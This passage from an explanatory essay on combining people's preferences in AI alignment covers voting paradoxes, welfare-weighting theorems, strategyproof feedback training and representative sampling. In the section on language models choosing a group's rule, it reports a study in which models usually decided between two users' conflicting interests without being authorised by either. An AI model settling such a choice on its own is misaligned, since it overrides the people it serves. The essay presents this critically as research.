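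Reversals were much less common among 129 university students in Japan and China who rated some of the same artworks. On a stricter measure, 3.1 percent of them went against the general preference, compared with 9.6 percent of the first group. The students also rated fashion and landscapes, and those who reversed the usual preference in one domain were no more likely to do so in another. A developer therefore could not use people's taste in art to predict who would dissent elsewhere.

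Higashi tested predictions of individuals and did not combine them into group decisions. One can infer from his results that averages mislead most where some people's preferences are the reverse of others'. If two pictures differ only in how figurative they are, and everyone prefers figurative art to some degree, a model of average preferences picks the one everyone prefers. If 28 of 100 people instead prefer abstract art, the same choice goes against the preferences of all 28, and the average score does not show this. Finer models would reveal the opposition, though under majority rule they would not change the decision.

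Under averaging, the outcome would depend on how strongly the two sides feel. If the 72 each have a weight of +1 on figurative art and the 28 each have −3, the average is −0.12 and the abstract picture wins. Differences in emphasis can also matter when options differ on several dimensions, as they did for the two groups in the self-driving car example.

### Modelling reasons as well as verdicts

A finer model can also change the group's answer without correcting any predictions, because it gives a new set of opinions to combine. Suppose nine doctors must decide whether to offer a patient a transplant. They agree that they should offer one only if the operation would probably succeed and the patient would keep up the treatment afterwards.

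| | Would the operation succeed? | Would the patient keep up treatment? | Offer the transplant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three doctors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three doctors | Yes | No | No |
| Three doctors | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | No, 6 to 3 |

A system that models only the doctors' verdicts refuses the transplant, while one that models their views on the two conditions finds a majority for each and, if it applies the agreed rule to those majorities, offers the transplant. The systems can reach these different decisions even if both predict every doctor perfectly. This problem is called the discursive dilemma. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalized it by proving that when questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can accept every combination of consistent opinions, treat all members alike, settle every question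 by the same standard using only the opinions on that question, and always produce complete and consistent answers.

If the two conditions are matters of fact, the choice between voting on the conditions and voting on the verdict affects how often the group is right. Suppose each doctor is right about each condition 70 percent of the time, independently. When both conditions hold, voting on the conditions approves the transplant 81 percent of the time. Voting on the verdict approves it only 48 percent of the time, because each doctor has to be right about both conditions to vote "yes", which has a 49 percent chance. When only one condition holds, voting on the verdict does better, correctly refusing 98 percent of the time compared with 91 percent. So modelling the reasons helps if wrongly refusing a transplant is the worse mistake. If the second condition were whether the patient deserved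 the organ, there might be no correct answer, and overruling six of the nine doctors would need a justification other than accuracy.

Predicting reasons also creates more opportunities for error. If a system predicts each doctor's vote with 90 percent accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets the majority right in a 6 to 3 vote 91 percent of the time. To follow the doctors' majorities on both conditions, it has to get two such votes right, which happens 83 percent of the time. Doctors who expect the system to count their reasons may also misreport them. If two of the three who doubt that the patient would keep up treatment also claim that the operation would fail, there is no longer a majority that expects the operation to succeed, and the system refuses the transplant, as they wanted.

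Past verdicts may not be enough to recover people's reasons. In the kidney studies, linear and two-step models predicted choices almost equally well, although they gave different accounts of how people decided. Two such models could predict the same verdict for every doctor but different majority judgments on a condition. A developer who wants to combine reasons would therefore need to ask members for them directly, and to check the predicted reasons against members' statements as well as their votes.

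## Choosing the aggregation rule and who may choose it

Two systems that both predicted the nine doctors perfectly could still reach opposite decisions about the transplant if they used different aggregation rules, so we cannot choose a rule just by modeling people better. The food charity uses the Borda count, the Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, and jury learning takes a median of averages. Each choice needs a justification other than predictive accuracy.

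### Harsanyi's case for adding up welfare

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports maximising a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. It has three premises:

1. Each member's preferences over uncertain prospects follow the axioms of expected utility. This means that a number, or utility, for each outcome can represent them, and the member prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected utility.
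2. The group's preferences follow the same axioms.
3. If every member prefers one prospect to another, so does the group. If every member is indifferent, so is the group.

The group's utility for an outcome x must then have the form

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where the weights w stay the same for every outcome.

A two-person example shows the idea of the proof. Ann's utilities for outcomes A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0.5, and Ben's are 0, 1 and 0.5. A coin toss between A and B gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, the same as C. Both are indifferent between the coin toss and C, so the group must be too, and its utility for C must be halfway between its utilities for A and B. Applying this argument to every possible mixture shows that the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities and is linear in them, so it must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that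 affects no decision. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because utilities carry more information than rankings.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) oppose aligning AI with people's combined preferences, and in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* they describe this theorem as the usual technical argument for doing so. The theorem doesn't justify ordinary reward training, though, because a reward model that ranks answers by Borda score isn't adding up utilities.

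The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. If A gives the only available kidney to Ann and B gives it to Ben, equal weights make a coin toss exactly as good as handing the kidney to Ann. Many people would call the toss fairer, since it gives Ben a chance. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that being passed over without a chance harms Ben, and that his utilities should include that harm.

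### Setting the weights

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, because someone with an equal chance of becoming any member, and no aversion to risk, would choose the option with the highest average utility. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their own position, but he thought they would give priority to the worst off.

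Equal weights also mean little until the members' utilities are on a common scale. Developers could rescale each member's utilities to run from 0 to 1, but this can reverse the decision. In version 2 of the welfare table for the 51 and the 49, A has the higher total. After rescaling, B wins 54.1 to 51, because the minority's small differences now count as much as the majority's large ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that comparing people's welfare requires a moral justification that utility theory cannot supply. They accept that some comparisons are clear. For example, if one person's refusal to wear a mask would make another severely ill, the illness matters more than the inconvenience of the mask. Supporters of adding up welfare can build on this, since many decisions need only a rough comparison. Rough comparisons help less when people's stakes are similar in size or hard to observe.

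### Disagreement about facts as well as values

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to hold the same beliefs, a condition that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit to Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. Without shared beliefs, people can agree on a decision for opposite reasons. For example, two people can both agree to a duel because each expects to win.

A hospital board has two members, a children's nurse and a doctor who treats the elderly, and is considering new software for prioritising patients. If the software favours children, the nurse's utility rises by 10 and the doctor's falls by 14. If it favours the elderly, these figures are reversed. Each member is 80 percent sure that it will favour their own patients, so each expects a gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 14 = 5.2, and both vote for it. But their combined utility falls by 4 in either case. A system that gave them equal weight and used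 any single estimate of the odds would therefore reject the software that both want.

One response is to disregard such agreement and show both members the same evidence before they vote. Critch and Russell instead kept the requirement of unanimity, under which a system must not behave in one way if all members, judging by their own initial beliefs, would prefer another. They showed that the system must then shift the members' weights as evidence arrives. It multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member had assigned to what happened, so members who predicted better gain influence.

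If a trial shows that the software favours children, the weights move from 50:50 to 80:20. Suppose the board next considers a children's ward that would raise the nurse's utility by 3 and lower the doctor's by 5. With equal weights, the board would reject the ward because the utilities sum to −2. With the new weights, it would approve the ward because 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4.

Both members could accept this arrangement in advance because each expected to gain influence. In effect, they bet their influence on their predictions. But elderly patients need just as much care even if their doctor misjudged some software. The arrangement is also harder to defend for people who never agreed to the bet, such as a population whose preferences a system only predicts.

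### Equal say, fair shares and near-unanimity

Majority rule avoids comparing welfare. Everyone has one vote, so those who lose had as much say as those who won. Nobody gains votes by claiming to care more, and no official has to judge whose stakes are higher. Supporters of adding up welfare reply that ignoring the stakes causes harm. In the Pell Grant example, majority rule lets 80 students avoid a minor annoyance even though 20 others badly need the information.

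An equal vote also does little for people who lose every time, so supporters of proportional rules would share out influence over a series of decisions. But if the rule counts every decision equally, a minority could get its way on the canteen menu and still lose every vote on pay. Weighting decisions by importance could correct this, but it again requires measuring people's stakes.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) suggest that AI systems should follow only the social preferences that people generally agree on. For example, society may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how to rank B against C. An AI system would then be socially aligned as long as it never contradicted the agreed part of the ranking. This protects minorities from a narrow majority, much as human rights protect certain interests while leaving other questions open.

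In the group of 51 and 49, everyone prefers B to C, so this approach rules out C but does not choose between A and B. Korinek and Balwit would accept near-universal agreement so that the approach covers more cases. But a much lower threshold would allow majority cycles again. In a cycle of three options, each person can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the majorities cannot all be larger than two thirds. A threshold above two thirds therefore prevents cycles among three options. By the same reasoning, preventing cycles among 100 options requires a threshold above 99 percent.

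Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that large groups agree on less than small ones, and that some choices will be contentious whatever the system does. A chatbot that declines to discuss assisted dying favors people who want it to refuse over people who want an answer. Korinek and Balwit leave such conflicts to governance, which must still find a way to settle them.

### Norms that people could agree to

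Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a contractualist approach in which developers align an AI system with norms suited to its role, instead of with people's combined preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate norms that each of them could accept as justified.

They give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories. If most say yes, adding up the answers may show what would please users, but not whether the copying is acceptable. Developers might give copyright holders a veto, reasoning that respecting people means taking their ownership claims seriously. When judging harmful content, developers might give more weight to the people it affects most, who may also understand the harm better.

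A practical argument for the approach is that people who will never agree on how to rank all outcomes may still agree that self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. By contrast, a single system that maximised humanity's total welfare would concentrate enormous power, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that no developer able to build it would have an incentive to do so. They suggest that where people cannot agree, systems could follow norms that people would hypothetically accept, or people could run separate systems if these have little effect on others.

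Supporters of aggregation can reply that hypothetical agreement also needs a procedure, because someone has to predict what people would accept and decide which objections are reasonable. Outsiders can check a vote count more easily than either judgement. Agreed norms also leave gaps. The rules of the road do not cover whom a car with failed brakes should hit, and the public constitution for a chatbot left similar gaps.

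The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept aggregation rules as practical tools. They object to treating such a rule as the standard that makes a decision right. On this view, the food charity could use the Borda count because it tolerates prediction errors, without claiming that Borda points measure what people deserve.

### Misreported preferences

A rule that is fair when people report their preferences honestly may still reward those who misreport them. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem affects every rule that uses people's rankings to pick one winner without using chance, if at least three options can win and no one person dictates the result. Under any such rule, there is some set of rankings for which somebody can get a better outcome by misreporting. The theorem does not establish how often such situations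 arise. It does not apply when the rule picks a member by lot to decide, or when everyone's preferences are single-peaked and the rule picks the median.

Annotators can exaggerate too. Developers might average ten annotators' ratings, from 0 to 10, of how cautious a chatbot should be. If nine of the ratings average 4 and the tenth annotator wants 5, her honest rating makes the result 4.1, but a rating of 10 makes it 4.6. An annotator who compares answers instead of entering a number could get a similar effect by always choosing the more cautious answer, even when she thinks it goes too far.

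*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines training as strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others report. A weaker version lets her gain at most a small amount ε. If the tenth annotator's loss is the squared distance between the result and what she wants, exaggerating reduces it by 0.65 with nine other annotators, but by only about 0.10 with 99. Each person therefore has less reason to lie in a larger group, although a whole faction that exaggerates can still move the result.

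Completely removing the incentive to lie can greatly reduce average welfare. Suppose each of ten annotators has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.9 to all ten. Picking an annotator at random and using their favourite gives nobody a reason to lie, but average welfare is only 0.1. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares policies by the ratio of their average welfare to the best achievable average, which is 11 percent for this lottery.

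### Whose answers represent the population

Honest annotators may still be the wrong people to ask. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, worked out how many answers are enough when each one comes from a randomly chosen person on a randomly chosen yes-or-no question. A policy's score is the average share of people who agree with its answers. For the sample to estimate every available policy's score to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

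(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

answers. Here c is a constant, and V, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of questions on which the available policies can give every combination of yes and no. The policy that agrees with the most answers in the sample then scores within 2ε of the best one.

Halving the permitted error requires slightly more than four times as many answers. More flexible models also need more data, because they can fit the quirks of their sample without matching the population. Raising V from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the requirement by more than 100. Qiu does not give c a value, so developers cannot calculate an exact sample size from the formula. The score gives agreement the same weight regardless of the stakes, and the analysis does not account for people who misreport their preferences.

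The most demanding assumption is random sampling. Suppose older people make up half of a population and 80 percent of them prefer a cautious answer, compared with 40 percent of younger people. Overall, 60 percent prefer it. If only a tenth of the annotators are older, about 44 percent of annotators will prefer it, however many annotators the developers hire. Developers can correct for age if they know about the difference, but not for differences they did not record.

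They must also decide which population the sample should represent. Korinek and Balwit point out that a company's AI system can serve its workers, shareholders and suppliers well while harming outsiders. A perfectly representative sample of a chatbot's users would likewise leave out copyright holders.

### Language models that choose a group's rule

Voting on the rule may not settle much. In the group of 51 and 49, the majority would favour head-to-head voting, which selects A, and the minority would favour the Borda count, which selects B. A majority vote between the two rules would repeat the original dispute. People can choose a rule more impartially before they know which side they will be on, though in practice they may not notice that there is a choice of rule.

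Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what language models do when two people who have each rated five options ask for a joint recommendation. In the main cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one with the highest minimum rating (the minimum being the lower of an option's two ratings). For example, one person's ratings were 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the other's were 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. The third option has the highest total (10), but the fourth has the highest minimum (4).

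Du used 1,000 sets of invented ratings and 1,000 sets of real film ratings, and 600 sets in each group contained this conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus received every set under three instructions, which produced 18,000 responses. When nobody said who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option in 93 to 98 percent of the conflict cases. When the users kept that choice for themselves, the models almost never recommended a single option, and nearly always explained which rule led to which option and asked the users to decide. When the users delegated the choice, the models always recommended one option, but they did not all favour the same rule. The table shows how often they picked the option with the highest total.

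| Model | Invented ratings, nobody assigned the choice | Invented ratings, choice delegated | Film ratings, nobody assigned the choice | Film ratings, choice delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 79% | 56% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% | 53% | 27% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59% | 81% | 61% | 86% |

When Du told the models which rule to use, they picked the correct option in all 1,500 trials, so poor arithmetic does not explain the differences. Du warns against treating the percentages as a model's fixed policy, because repeating an identical prompt changed the selected option in 8 to 20 percent of cases.

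The study covers only pairs of people with numerical ratings and a single exchange, so it does not show what happens in a longer negotiation. But in that setting, an explicit instruction was enough to make the models return the choice to the users. Without one, the models usually chose between the two people's interests without authorisation from either.

### Whether losers accept the decision

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who lose a decision to accept it as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could increase it among 181 online participants in the United States. They voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic job applicants.

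The researchers randomly varied two parts of the process. Some participants first had a 45-minute voice interview with an AI system about their lives and views. Some saw a display that placed interviewees by their predicted support for each proposal, and could listen to recordings of the interviewees' experiences. Participants therefore had the interview, the display, both or neither. The researchers then told everyone that the decision had gone against their vote.

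The display increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations (90 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 1.01) and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Its effect on willingness to comply was smaller and less certain, at 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64). The display seems to have made losing more acceptable to participants, but it did not measurably change their positions on the policies.

The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but did not significantly increase trust. It also weakened the effect of the display, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview may have made people more invested in the process, and so more disappointed when they lost. One interviewed participant who did not see the display said that a win would mean the group had listened, but she would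 not feel heard after a loss.

The decisions had no real consequences, so the experiment does not show whether people would comply with an actual policy. The display also combined predictions, biographies and recordings, which makes it impossible to tell which part mattered. The researchers fixed every outcome in advance and, to make each loss believable, chose which interviewees to display so that average predicted support matched the outcome. Participants who saw the selected interviewees trusted the outcome more than those who did not, so their trust cannot be evidence that the process was fair.
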